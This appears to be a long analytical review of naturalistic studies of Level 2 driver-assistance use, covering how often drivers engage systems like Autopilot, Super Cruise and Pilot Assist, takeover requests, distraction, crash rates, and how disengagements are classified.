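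Perez and colleagues describe the vehicles as "participant-owned" only in passing, when explaining why their results deserve more confidence, and don't say how they recruited the owners. The cars covered 191,328 miles in 49,655 trips, an average of about 4,100 miles per car. The Teslas in the MIT study averaged much more, roughly 14,700 miles each, if the final data came from the same 22 cars.

The researchers counted Level 2 as active when adaptive cruise control and the steering assistance were both on for at least five seconds, and they ignored interruptions shorter than that. Their headline result is that the features were active for 7.2 minutes of an average 22.8-minute trip, or about 32% of the time. But this average includes only trips on which the driver used Level 2 at least once. There were 3,588 of these, or 7.2% of all trips. (The two 7.2s are unrelated.) The totals in the report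 allow several other shares:

| Denominator | Level 2 active | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on trips with any use | 25,855 minutes | 81,832 minutes | 31.6% |
| All driving time | 25,855 minutes | 470,990 minutes | 5.5% |
| Miles on trips with any use | 28,048 miles | 60,327 miles | 46.5% |
| All miles | 28,048 miles | 191,328 miles | 14.7% |
| All trips | 3,588 trips | 49,655 trips | 7.2% |

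The report also gives a total of 51,978 miles for the trips with any use, which would raise their share to 54%. The 14.7% figure is the same whichever total is right.

Leaving out trips without any Level 2 use removes most of the driving that people did entirely by hand. Trips with some use made up 17.4% of driving time, and Level 2 was active for 31.6% of that, or 5.5% of all driving time. Its share of miles is higher because the average speed was 65 mph with Level 2 active and 24 mph for all driving. The share of trips with some use can also be misleading, since half of all recorded trips were shorter than half a mile and gave drivers little reason to switch the system on.

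The Subaru drivers used Level 2 for 14.7% of all miles, less than half the 34.8% among MIT's Tesla owners. Perez and colleagues conclude that use in these non-luxury cars was common and comparable with earlier findings for luxury models, which may be true of trips where drivers used Level 2 at all. The drivers differed as well as the cars. People who paid for an early Tesla were often buying the technology, whereas Subaru buyers may have got the features with the car. Perez and colleagues give no shares for individual drivers, so a few heavy users could account for much of the 14.7%.

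Perez and colleagues also compare two different measures when they write that their drivers used Level 2 for two to five minutes longer than drivers in earlier research. Their 7.2 minutes is the total for a trip, while the earlier figures, including 4.8 minutes for Autopilot in the MIT data, are for a single period of engagement. The Subaru drivers activated Level 2 a total of 20,043 times, or 5.6 times per trip with any use, so the average activation lasted about 1.3 minutes, less than the Tesla owners' average. This may be partly because an activation ended when either feature switched off, even if the other stayed on.

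Most of this use was on the kinds of roads the systems were meant for. Where the researchers could identify the road, motorways accounted for 74% of the Level 2 miles and residential and other minor roads for about 1%. But drivers were at least 10 mph over the speed limit for 28% of the Level 2 miles where the limit was known, which suggests that many had set the cruise control that high.

The data included no crashes, and none of the nine near-crashes happened with Level 2 active. In the closest case, Level 2 had switched off at least seven seconds earlier. So few events are weak evidence about whether the features made driving safer.

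### No later share for owners' cars

Tesla's newer FSD (Supervised) also drives on city streets under the driver's supervision, so owners could hand over many miles that early Autopilot users had to drive themselves. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports nearly 2 billion miles driven on the system in 2025, but not the total miles those cars drove. None of the studies cited here gives a share of miles for FSD (Supervised), or any later share from recordings of owners' cars, though such a figure may exist. Applying 34.8% to today's Teslas would be a guess, and could well be too low for owners who now use the system in town.

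## Month-long trials with loaned cars

Researchers have lent out cars with driver-assistance systems to see how people other than owners use them, and how drivers behave while still learning the system. Owners have usually chosen their car, and sometimes its assistance system, before researchers record them. Each borrower gets an hour or two of training, then uses the car for everyday trips for about four weeks and decides when to switch the assistance on.

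Lending cars lets researchers choose the drivers and compare several makes, whereas a study of owners has to take whoever bought the car. In the trial by Russell and colleagues, each car went to twelve drivers in turn, balanced by sex and age. Loans also let researchers observe people who have little experience with driver assistance. Only 31% of the drivers in this trial had ever driven a car with a feature such as adaptive cruise control, and 29% had driven one with any kind of steering assistance.

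A drawback of month-long loans is that the cars are new to the drivers. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation*, which announces a newer study, criticizes earlier research for mostly covering the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers who hardly knew the cars. Participants in loan trials also didn't choose to pay for the system. Some would never have bought it, which should pull average use below that of owners, but curiosity and recent training could push it up. Nobody knows whether the two effects cancel out.

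### Five makes around Washington

Russell and colleagues collected data from September 2016 to December 2017 in a trial sponsored by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They leased two each of the 2017 Audi Q7, 2015 Infiniti Q50, 2016 Mercedes-Benz E350, 2015 Tesla Model S (software version 8.0) and 2016 Volvo XC90. A researcher visited each driver for about 90 minutes, explained the controls, demonstrated the assistance on the road, then rode along while the driver tried it. The researcher's instructions were modelled on what a buyer might hear from a dealer and included keeping hands on the wheel at all times. Nobody told the drivers how much to use the assistance.

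The 120 drivers averaged 1,805 miles each, which divide up as follows:

| State of the system | Miles | Share of all miles | Share of miles at or above 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features active | 70,384 | 32.5% | 43.1% |
| One feature active | 50,454 | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| None active, 40 mph or more | 42,388 | 19.6% | 26.0% |
| Below 40 mph | 53,359 | 24.6% | – |

"Both features active" meant different things in different cars. In the Audi and the Volvo, the steering assistance normally came on by itself, and drivers who wanted only cruise control had to take extra steps to switch it off. Mercedes and Tesla drivers had to use a lever. Some systems steered only when the car approached a lane marking, while others kept it centred in the lane. Part of the 43.1% therefore reflects default settings, and perhaps some gentle lane-keeping that drivers barely noticed. Russell and colleagues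 pooled the five makes, so it is unknown how large that part is.

Russell and colleagues chart the mix of states for each of the four weeks without giving the percentages, and report no differences over time. But drivers' trust in the cruise control rose from 5.59 to 5.92 on a seven-point scale, so their opinion of it was still changing. The researchers acknowledge that four weeks is short compared with earlier naturalistic studies, some of which lasted years.

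The share depends heavily on the road and the instructions, as a side study shows. Forty-eight other people each made one round trip of about 250 miles in a Tesla, mostly on an interstate, after a researcher told them to use the assistance whenever they felt comfortable. They had both features active for 9,143 of 10,401 miles, or 88%. Because the route was assigned, this figure measures how much driving people will hand over on a suitable road when invited to. The 43.1% figure is better evidence of ordinary use.

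### Rain, traffic and type of road

Russell and colleagues also modelled how conditions affected use. They ranked use in three levels (no feature, one feature or both features), so an odds ratio below 1 means that drivers were less likely to be at a higher level.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Clear weather | 0.53 | 0.39–0.70 |
| Restricted traffic | Free or stable traffic | 0.82 | 0.70–0.96 |
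| Interstate or similar, controlled access | Business or industrial road | 2.14 | 1.66–2.76 |
| Divided highway, uncontrolled access | Business or industrial road | 1.45 | 1.03–2.05 |
| One-way road | Two-way road | 0.25 | 0.16–0.39 |

If the share with both features active is 43% in good conditions, an odds ratio of 0.53 lowers it to about 29% in rain, and a ratio of 0.82 lowers it to 38% in restricted traffic. Drivers clearly used the systems less in rain, but many still used them, although their trainer had named heavy rain as a condition in which the systems might not work. The low figure for one-way roads may come from ramps, where few people would bother to switch anything on. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, by Strayer and Cooper, reports similar caution among other drivers, who were less likely to report using automation where the road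 conditions were riskier.

These results come from the coded epochs. Russell and colleagues capped the number of epochs for each system state, so the raw percentages are useless for estimating how often people drove with assistance in the rain. Odds ratios are much less sensitive to this kind of sampling.

Drivers used the features more on longer trips. At least one feature was active in 85% of the epochs from the longest trips, which averaged 159 minutes, and in 71% of those from the shortest, which averaged 33 minutes. The counts behind these percentages include 172 more epochs with a feature active than Russell and colleagues list in their sample, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

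### When the car asked for the driver's hands

In four of the five models, the car issued a takeover request when it detected no steering input from the driver. The Infiniti did so when it crossed a lane marking. Russell and colleagues sampled 449 requests, and in 331 of them the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Anyone who counted requests in a log as hands-off driving would be wrong about three times in four. Drivers complained 46 times that the requests confused or annoyed them. (A summary table late in the report swaps the hands-on and hands-off percentages.)

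In the other 118 cases, the driver's hands were off the wheel. Drivers reacted to 95 of these requests within five seconds by looking at the instrument panel, reaching for the wheel or braking. Their mean reaction time was 0.94 seconds. They put a hand back on the wheel in 83 cases, after 1.79 seconds on average.

Both averages leave out the slowest responses. Coders saw no reaction within five seconds in 23 cases. Counting each of these as five seconds raises the mean reaction time from 0.94 to 1.73 seconds, and the same correction raises the mean time to put a hand back from 1.79 to 2.74 seconds. The corrected means are minimum values, because some drivers may have taken longer or never responded.

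In 35 cases, no hand returned to the wheel, which Russell and colleagues attribute to drivers testing the car. They describe six such cases, all in daylight and clear weather, with the driver looking ahead. In four of them, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel. The explanation is convincing for those six, but they do not describe the other 29 individually.

Three of the models showed a silent attention reminder on the display before a takeover request. Drivers responded to only 21 of 129 reminders, but Russell and colleagues looked for reminders only in the run-up to a takeover request. Their sample therefore excluded any reminder that got the driver's hands back on the wheel in time, so the low response rate isn't strong evidence that visual reminders fail. MIT's sample of Autopilot disengagements has the opposite bias because it left out the lapses.

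### Side tasks and glances

Coders found a side task in 60% of epochs with both features active, 62% with one and 66% with none. During side tasks, drivers looked away from the road for 13.2% of the time with both features active, 11.2% with one and 11.7% with none. Neither pattern was statistically significant after Russell and colleagues adjusted for the road, weather, traffic and driver, though the pattern in how often side tasks occurred came very close (p = 0.051).

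The two patterns roughly offset each other. Multiplying the share of epochs with a task by the time spent looking away gives about 8% both with full assistance and with none. Phone use was also similar. Drivers browsed on a phone in 3.8% of epochs with both features active and 4.9% with none, and texted in 0.4% of epochs in both conditions. The results show no sign of a large increase in distraction, but a modest one is harder to rule out because Russell and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference in glances.

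When drivers were not doing a side task, coders recorded eight glances longer than two seconds at the instrument cluster with both features active, and one in each of the other states. Coders counted these as off-road glances, even if the driver was checking on the system.

A comparison like this can also confuse the effect of the system with the effect of the circumstances in which people choose to use it. Cooper and colleagues found that drivers turned automation on when driving demanded little of them and they were already at risk of fatigue. A tired driver on an empty motorway may look away more with or without assistance. Researchers can adjust statistically for circumstances that coders record, such as traffic, but not for boredom. They can also use experimental controls. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) describes a trial in which people drove study cars on their commute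 for six to eight weeks, with several control conditions to even out differences in road, weather and traffic. However, such controls take away some of the choice that a naturalistic study is meant to record.

### What 71 crashes and near-crashes can show

Russell and colleagues found five crashes and 66 near-crashes. The intervals in the last column follow from the counts, assuming the events were independent.

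| State of the system | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features active | 13 | 0.18 | 0.10–0.32 |
| One feature active | 11 | 0.22 | 0.11–0.39 |
| None active, above 40 mph | 7 | 0.16 | 0.07–0.34 |
| None active, below 40 mph | 40 | 0.75 | 0.54–1.02 |

Comparing event rates without accounting for speed is misleading. With both features active, drivers had 62% fewer events per mile than in all their driving with no feature active. Nearly all of that gap comes from slow traffic, where near-crashes were common and the systems were mostly off. Above 40 mph, the rate was 12% higher with both features active than with none, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% lower to 180% higher, so assistance could have halved the risk or doubled it. Estimating the ratio to within about 20% would require about 230 events in each condition, or well over a million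 miles in each at these rates.

In the only crash with both features active, a driver tried to enter a buses-only lane and hit the gate at low speed. The driver had braked first, which overrode the system. Three of the other crashes were kerb strikes and one was a parking bump. Of the twelve near-crashes with both features active, nine involved hard braking behind another vehicle, and three involved a vehicle merging or drifting into the driver's lane. Drivers often complained that the cruise control braked late, and Russell and colleagues suggest that it might have handled some of these cases if the driver had waited.

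None of the 71 dangerous events involved a takeover request, so drivers had to notice the problem themselves. A quick response to a request therefore shows only part of their readiness to take over.

### Range Rovers and Volvos

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and MIT ran another loan trial with fewer cars, and reported use separately for each class of road. They lent out two 2016 Range Rover Evoques, which had adaptive cruise control, and two 2017 Volvo S90s, which also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring. (MIT has lent out Cadillacs with the hands-free Super Cruise system in a similar way.)

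Evoque drivers used cruise control for 40% of their miles on interstates and other freeways, according to IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019). The Volvo drivers used assistance less, and the split between its two forms changed after a software update:

| Share of S90 freeway miles | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist | 11% | 20% |
| Cruise control alone | 11% | 8% |
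| Either | 22% | 28% |

Even after the update, the Volvo drivers handed over a smaller share of their freeway miles than the Evoque drivers did, although the Volvo could do more. Different people drove the two models, so this may reflect the drivers as much as the cars. Both shares are well below the 43.1% from Washington, but that figure covers miles driven above 40 mph rather than freeway miles. Drivers also had to choose Pilot Assist separately, whereas two of the Washington models added steering by default. Ian Reagan of IIHS said that with use so low, and most cars still without these features, he did not expect automation to reduce crashes any time soon.

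### Did the update raise the use of Pilot Assist?

Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, say that the new software was "associated with" a doubling of freeway mileage on Pilot Assist. This cautious wording is appropriate because no driver used both versions.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the trial, shows this. Ten people drove the S90s before a software update in June 2017, ten others drove them between that update and another in July 2018, and nine more drove them after the second update. The 2019 comparison covers two versions of the software, so it probably compares the first group with the second.

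The update could have increased Pilot Assist mileage even if drivers behaved as before. A researcher who knew both cars took a test drive after the update and found that the steering assistance now stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as bends, tunnels and exits without lane lines. Volvo confirmed that it had meant to make lane centring more available, and said that drivers could now steer more themselves before the system went inactive.

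This could also explain part of the fall in the use of cruise control alone. When lane centring dropped out in the older version, the car may have continued on cruise control, and coders may have counted those miles as cruise control alone. Keeping the steering on would then shift those miles to Pilot Assist. But the fall of three percentage points can account for at most a third of the nine-point rise in Pilot Assist. The rest would have to come from miles that the earlier group drove without assistance.

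Chance is a strong rival explanation with groups this small. For two groups of ten, the 95% margin on a difference between their average shares is

**2.10 × s × √(2 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.94 × s**

where s is the standard deviation between drivers. A nine-point difference exceeds this margin only if s is below about 9.6 points. IIHS reports that some drivers did not use the systems at all while others used them a lot, so the true spread was probably wider.

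The groups differed in other ways too. Two people in the second group said they already drove a car with adaptive cruise control a couple of times a day, while the most experienced in the first group had done so only a couple of times a year. The first group drove from November to June and the second from June to March. Training is a less likely cause because it was much the same for both groups. Only the third group heard a presentation that stressed the systems' benefits, which complicates comparing it with the other groups, including on how drivers' attention changed over the four weeks.

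The update probably increased the use of Pilot Assist, because the mechanism is direct and Volvo intended the increase, but the trial doesn't show by how much. Researchers could have learned more by keeping one S90 on the old software for the same months, or by recording the same people before and after the update, but the dealer installed it during routine servicing and nobody at MIT or IIHS had asked for it.

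### Less use on bends

Drivers of the same cars used the systems less on sharper bends. Hu, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, compared freeway bends with a radius under 2,292 feet (about 700 metres) with stretches that were straight or nearly so. Allowing for traffic, drivers were 71.6% less likely to use cruise control in the Evoque on the sharper bends. In the S90, they were 74.6% less likely to use Pilot Assist and 66.3% less likely to use cruise control.

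The size of the drop depends on whether "likelihood" means odds or probability. Hu and colleagues used logistic regression, which normally gives changes in odds. If the figure is a change in odds, a driver who used cruise control on 40% of straight stretches would use it on about 16% of the sharper bends. If it is a change in probability, the driver would use it on 11% of them.

Lane centring that drops out on bends could explain the result for Pilot Assist, but not the similar result for cruise control, which does not steer. Drivers who brake for a bend would also cancel the cruise control, so drivers probably caused many of these disengagements themselves, whether or not they were thinking about the system's limits. Hu and colleagues expect that drivers would have more confidence in systems that handle bends better, and so would use them more.

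### Roads the manuals do not intend

Volvo's manual describes Pilot Assist as mainly for long trips on highways and other limited-access roads, in an even flow of traffic, but the car does not restrict its use to those conditions. According to IIHS, other manuals specify only "highway use", which leaves unclear whether a fast main road with junctions counts. The distinction matters because these systems did not react to traffic lights or stop signs, and could have trouble with stopped vehicles and staying in lane through a junction.

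On main roads other than freeways, drivers used the Evoque's cruise control for 7% of their miles and the updated Pilot Assist for 11%. A few people used them far more, including one Evoque driver who had cruise control on for 41% of such miles and one S90 driver who had Pilot Assist on for 30%. Reagan and colleagues called this "potential misuse" in 2019, which was suitably cautious because the manuals were vague.

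In Washington, Russell and colleagues classed 247 (19%) of the 1,295 epochs with both features active as improper use. In 140 of them the driver was not on an interstate or divided highway, in 81 it was raining, and in 45 the driver's hands were off the wheel. Nineteen epochs met two of these conditions. The rate did not change over the four weeks, and coders saw no driver defeat the system, for example by attaching a weight to the wheel. Perez and colleagues likewise concluded from their Subaru recordings that excessive misuse may be less common than expected.

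The 140 epochs on unsuitable roads make up 11% of the sampled epochs with both features active. This is not comparable with the 11% for Pilot Assist, which is a share of all miles on main roads other than freeways. A driver who rarely leaves the freeway but always keeps the system on when doing so would do little of their assisted driving on unsuitable roads, but would have the system on for nearly all their miles there.

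## Classifying who ends assisted driving, the driver or the system

A driver who brakes for a bend switches off the cruise control. If the lane markings fade on the same bend, the lane centring may switch itself off. In both cases the car's log records the change from "on" to "off" to a fraction of a second, but not the reason for it. Researchers use data from the pedals, steering wheel, buttons and alerts to work out whether the driver or the system ended the assistance. They also need the road video to work out why, though sometimes only the driver knows the reason.

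Researchers classify switches by who initiated them and whether they were necessary. Following a scheme by Lu, *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* lists three kinds: human-initiated optional, human-initiated compulsory and system-initiated compulsory. A driver who takes over because they feel like driving makes an optional switch, while one who takes over because the car isn't slowing for a queue makes a compulsory one. Both may press the brake and leave the same record, even though only the second was making up for the system's failure to act.

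### A procedure for coding one event

The procedure below classifies who ended the assistance separately from why it ended. It uses the recording from 10 seconds before the change in status to 10 seconds after it.

1. Record what ended: the steering, the speed control or both. Ignore interruptions too short to be real.
2. Look for a takeover request or a fault message. If one came before any driver input that could have ended the assistance, label the disengagement system-initiated, even if the driver's hands finally ended the steering.
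3. If no request came first, look for a cancel button, the brake or a firm turn of the wheel, and label the disengagement driver-initiated if one of these came before the change. A threshold helps here. The paper on obstacle avoidance cites one by Zeeb, who counted a takeover as successful once the steering angle passed 2° or the brake pedal 10%.
4. If there was neither a request nor an input, check the video and the other signals for a cause, such as missing lane lines. Without one, label the event "unknown", because the recorder may have missed a button.
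5. Code the reason separately from the road scene, for example as a planned exit, a response to traffic, an unwanted action by the system, or unclear.

In an invented but realistic case, a driver using Cadillac's hands-free Super Cruise presses the accelerator to get closer to the car ahead. Three seconds later, the cruise control can no longer brake hard enough for the shorter gap, and the car issues a takeover request. The driver starts to steer 1.8 seconds after that, and the lane centring stops.

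Under the procedure, this event is system-initiated, because pressing the accelerator only overrode the speed control and the request came before the steering. The recorded reason is "driver acceleration". A coder who looked only at the last input before "off", or who looked for the original cause, would call the event driver-initiated. Recording the reason lets researchers exclude the event when counting technical failures and keep it when studying how people respond to sudden requests.

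Step 3 depends on the make of car. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car when the driver steers, whereas Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on while the driver adjusts position within the lane. Edging away from a lorry ten times would therefore be logged as ten disengagements with Super Cruise but none with BlueCruise.

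Silent exits are a problem for drivers as well as coders. AAA tested assistance systems in heavy traffic for its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) and recommended more obvious alerts when a feature deactivates, so that drivers know whether it is on. The test used evaluators, so it can't show how often ordinary drivers miss a deactivation. If a driver does miss one, the log will show a disengagement with no takeover for some time afterwards.

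### Ten transfers of control per trip

In a study of Super Cruise, MIT researchers distinguished transfers of control initiated by the driver from those initiated by the system. Super Cruise works only on mapped, limited-access highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is facing the road. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. The resulting paper, *Driver Behavior and the Use of Automation in Real-World Driving* (2021), reported an average of 9.98 transfers of control per drive, of which the system initiated fewer than 1%, according to Dalgaard (2021) in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*.

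Pnina Gershon, the lead author, found "a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system", as Dalgaard quotes her. She had instead expected drivers to switch the automation on when it became available and off when they left the highway.

The average of ten transfers per trip cannot cover every trip, because Gershon's team counted 5,343 transfers in 1,690 trips, or about 3.2 per trip. An average of 9.98 implies about 535 trips, presumably those on which the driver used some automation. Dalgaard also does not make clear whether switching the system back on counts as a transfer. If it does, drivers took back control about five times on such a trip.

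The team sorted the driver-initiated transfers into three levels from a standard model of the driving task. Strategic decisions concern the whole trip and involve planning minutes ahead. Manoeuvres, such as lane changes, take seconds, and control consists of continual small corrections to steering and speed. A driver who takes over for a long stretch to prepare for an exit has made a strategic transfer. The levels should differ in timing and in how the car moves, since a driver planning an exit can slow down gently, while one correcting a drift has to act at once.

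Dalgaard concluded that the drivers weren't responding to danger but preferred to drive. The classification isn't enough to support that conclusion. One driver may take the wheel before a busy merge because she enjoys merging, and another because the system frightened him there last week, but both transfers belong at the same level.

### When Super Cruise asked for the driver back

A second study by the MIT researchers, *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023), covers only the events that the system initiated. Fourteen drivers each borrowed a 2018 CT6 for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. Software flagged the moments when Super Cruise issued an immediate takeover request, and trained coders checked each one on video. They found 265 requests in 5,514 miles on Super Cruise, or about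 one every 21 miles. The number per driver ranged from 0 to 52.

Three-quarters of the requests came in daylight and 91% on dry roads, conditions that Gershon and colleagues call relatively favourable. But most driving takes place in such conditions, so we can't tell whether rain made requests more likely without knowing what share of the engaged miles were driven on dry roads.

They analysed the 187 events in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least 10 seconds. Drivers' glances shifted from the road to the instruments:

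| Where drivers looked | 10 seconds before | 10 seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 80% | 69% |
| Instrument cluster | 6% | 24% |
| Down or at the centre console | 8% | 3% |

The shift looks larger in a shorter window. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, a conference paper by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer on the same events, compares the 5 seconds before each event with the 5 seconds after. Glances at the road fell from 83% to 68%.

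Drivers looked away from the road more often after the requests, but the length of their off-road glances didn't change significantly. Their gaze moved between areas 845 times in the 10 seconds before the requests and 1,218 times in the 10 seconds after. The 85th percentile for the length of looks at the road fell from 6.6 seconds to 1.8. The researchers suggest that drivers were checking the display to find out what had happened. If so, the problem is partly one of design, and a clearer message might let drivers look back at the road sooner. Drivers also glanced down or at the centre console less, which suggests that they put their side tasks aside.

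After a request, drivers' hand positions settled much faster than their glances. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 78% of the time before a request. Little changed in the first 0.6 seconds after it, but by 1.5 seconds most drivers had at least one hand back on the wheel. Glances at the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds, and still stayed below their earlier level. An algorithm detected these times from changes of direction in the average over all events, so they don't measure how long any one driver took.

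Drivers with their hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume active steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with a hand on it. At 65 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds, but Super Cruise keeps centring it until the driver steers. The comparison wasn't randomised, and drivers may have kept a hand on the wheel where they expected a request to take over.

These times are not directly comparable with the 1.79 seconds that Russell and colleagues measured in their five makes of car, because theirs is the time until a hand touched the wheel and the Cadillac figure is the time until the driver steered. Wintersberger, Green and Riener proposed a taxonomy of handovers in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* so that researchers define the periods they time and others can compare them.

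### How 265 requests fit a figure under 1%

The two MIT studies appear to contradict each other. Both describe 14 people who each drove a CT6 for a month, so they probably draw on the same loans. The first study found that the system initiated fewer than 1% of 5,343 transfers, or fewer than 54. The second found 265 system-initiated events, which would be 5% even of all 5,343 transfers.

The gap probably comes from what happened after each request. In 89% of cases, Super Cruise stopped steering but adaptive cruise control stayed on. In the other 11%, the driver went straight to manual driving. If the first study counted a transfer as system-initiated only when the driver had to take over everything, about 29 of the 265 would qualify. That is 0.5% of 5,343, which is consistent with "fewer than 1%".

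| | 2021 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Events counted | Transfers of control | Takeover requests from Super Cruise |
| System-initiated | Under 1%, so fewer than 54 | 265 |
| Denominator | 5,343 transfers | 5,514 miles on Super Cruise |

This explanation depends on an assumption about the 2021 definition, though the arithmetic supports it. The choice of denominator adds to the confusion, because the system's percentage of transfers depends on how often drivers intervene. If drivers had intervened half as often, the system's share would have nearly doubled with no additional requests, while requests per engaged mile would have stayed about the same.

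If the two studies cover the same loans, Super Cruise drove 5,514 of about 22,000 miles, or roughly 25%. Gershon and colleagues put its share of highway driving at almost half.

### Four or five kinds of takeover

Another way to classify takeovers is by what the car did next. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) examines 214 takeovers from Super Cruise and 525 from Autopilot in MIT's recordings. The Super Cruise trips, in Cadillacs, date from 2018 to 2021, and the Autopilot trips, in Teslas, date from 2016 to 2018. Each event had at least 10 seconds of assisted driving followed by 10 seconds of manual driving.

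The researchers described each takeover by the car's speed at disengagement and by its largest changes of speed and steering in the next 10 seconds. A clustering algorithm then started with every takeover as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose union added least to the spread within groups. The researchers decided where to stop by looking at the resulting tree. They settled on four groups for Super Cruise and five for Autopilot:

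| Type of takeover | Super Cruise: number, mean speed | Autopilot: number, mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143, 63 mph | 324, 63 mph |
| Braking | 52, 58 mph | 119, 52 mph |
| Accelerating | 12, 24 mph | 42, 26 mph |
| Evasive manoeuvre | 7, 12 mph | 25, 18 mph |
| Right swerve | – | 14, 14 mph |

(The Autopilot groups add up to 524, one fewer than the stated total.) The car hardly changed speed or direction in about two-thirds of the takeovers on each system.

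Drivers who took over by braking were often about to leave the highway. Among Super Cruise takeovers followed by an exit within a minute, the exit came an average of 14.5 seconds after a braking takeover and 30.1 seconds after a normal one. For Autopilot, the averages were 15.0 and 22.2 seconds. When no exit followed, drivers who braked were usually approaching much slower traffic. Yang and colleagues therefore place normal and braking takeovers at the strategic or manoeuvre level.

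The researchers attribute most of the low-speed takeovers to unwanted actions by the system. Before drivers took over by accelerating, for example, Super Cruise had slowed the car by an average of 11.5 mph as it approached the vehicle ahead. A driver who found that excessive would press the accelerator. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on 12 takeovers by six drivers, and the same pattern would appear if traffic were about to speed up again.

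The group names also sound more dramatic than the measurements justify. The seven "evasive" manoeuvres on Super Cruise took place at 12 mph, and the maximum steering-wheel angle averaged about 11°. A "right swerve" at 14 mph with the wheel turned 60° could be an ordinary right turn, since Autopilot also worked on roads with junctions.

Hard braking isn't a reliable sign of danger either. In the Super Cruise braking group, peak deceleration averaged 4.85 m/s², which would feel close to an emergency stop to many passengers, but the braking often happened just at an exit. The Tesla average was 1.99 m/s². The Cadillac's accelerations are about twice the Tesla's in the other groups too, so the difference may come partly from how the cars recorded acceleration.

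Yang and colleagues studied 16 drivers, all men, and identified takeovers from changes in system status. They describe no step for removing events that the system initiated, so some may remain among the takeovers they treat as the driver's choice.

### 16,446 disengagements from openpilot logs

A far larger collection comes from openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners install in their cars. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used its logs to build ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, 2,585 drives and 99 car models. Some recordings come from their own cars around Tampa, Florida, and others from volunteers. The car's factory system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips, while openpilot only recorded, and openpilot was driving in the rest.

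Each clip runs for 20 seconds, with the disengagement in the middle, and combines road video with data on speed, pedals, steering, the system's status and the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou call every change from engaged to disengaged a takeover, whoever caused it. Software first flagged likely manoeuvres, and reviewers then sorted the clips by what was happening on the road:

| Situation | Clips | Share |
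|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane or following a car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

In 60% of clips, the driver was turning, stopping at a junction or changing lanes. Wang and Zhou excluded these clips because they offer little evidence of how well the system was working. They kept 6,206 manually confirmed events in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle.

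That filter depends on human judgement. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, they agreed on 79.4%. Cohen's kappa was 0.53, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The retained set therefore probably includes some planned manoeuvres and omits some real interventions.

To see whether the driver or the system moved first, Wang and Zhou calculated

**lead time = time of disengagement − time of first brake or steering input**

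The lead time was positive in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, meaning the driver acted while the system was still on. The median was 0.08 seconds, less than two frames of the video. Pressing the brake often switches the system off, so much of this interval is the time the car needs to react to the pedal.

In the other 34.4%, the braking or steering began at or after the disengagement. The system may have ended the assistance in some of these cases, but a driver may also press the cancel button and brake a moment later, and small timing errors between signals can reverse the recorded order. Wang and Zhou found better evidence in a subset of 308 disengagements that occurred while the car was closing on another vehicle. Braking led to 209 of them, steering without a pedal to 18 and the accelerator to 15. In 54, the only such input came more than two seconds before the disengagement,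 and in 12 there was none. The system may have ended the assistance in those 12 cases (4%), but the data would look the same if the driver had pressed a cancel button.

### What happened to the gap after a takeover

Wang and Zhou measured danger with time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speeds:

**TTC = gap ÷ closing speed**

A car 30 metres behind another and travelling 5 m/s faster has a time to collision (TTC) of 6 seconds. If the car behind isn't closing the gap, TTC is undefined.

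In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance ended. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision (TTC) in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five, so any danger often peaked after the driver had taken over. When the driver braked, average TTC reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

A lower TTC does not mean that the driver braked too late or too little. Let s be the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the car behind is braking than the one ahead. Then TTC changes at the rate

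**change in TTC per second = −1 + (s × b) ÷ c²**

With a 30-metre gap and a closing speed of 5 m/s, TTC starts to rise only if b exceeds 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83 m/s², but half that, 0.42 m/s², is enough to avoid a collision. If a driver brakes at a steady 0.6 m/s², TTC falls from 6.0 to 5.5 seconds before it recovers, and the driver never comes near the other car. This safe takeover would count among the 78.5%.

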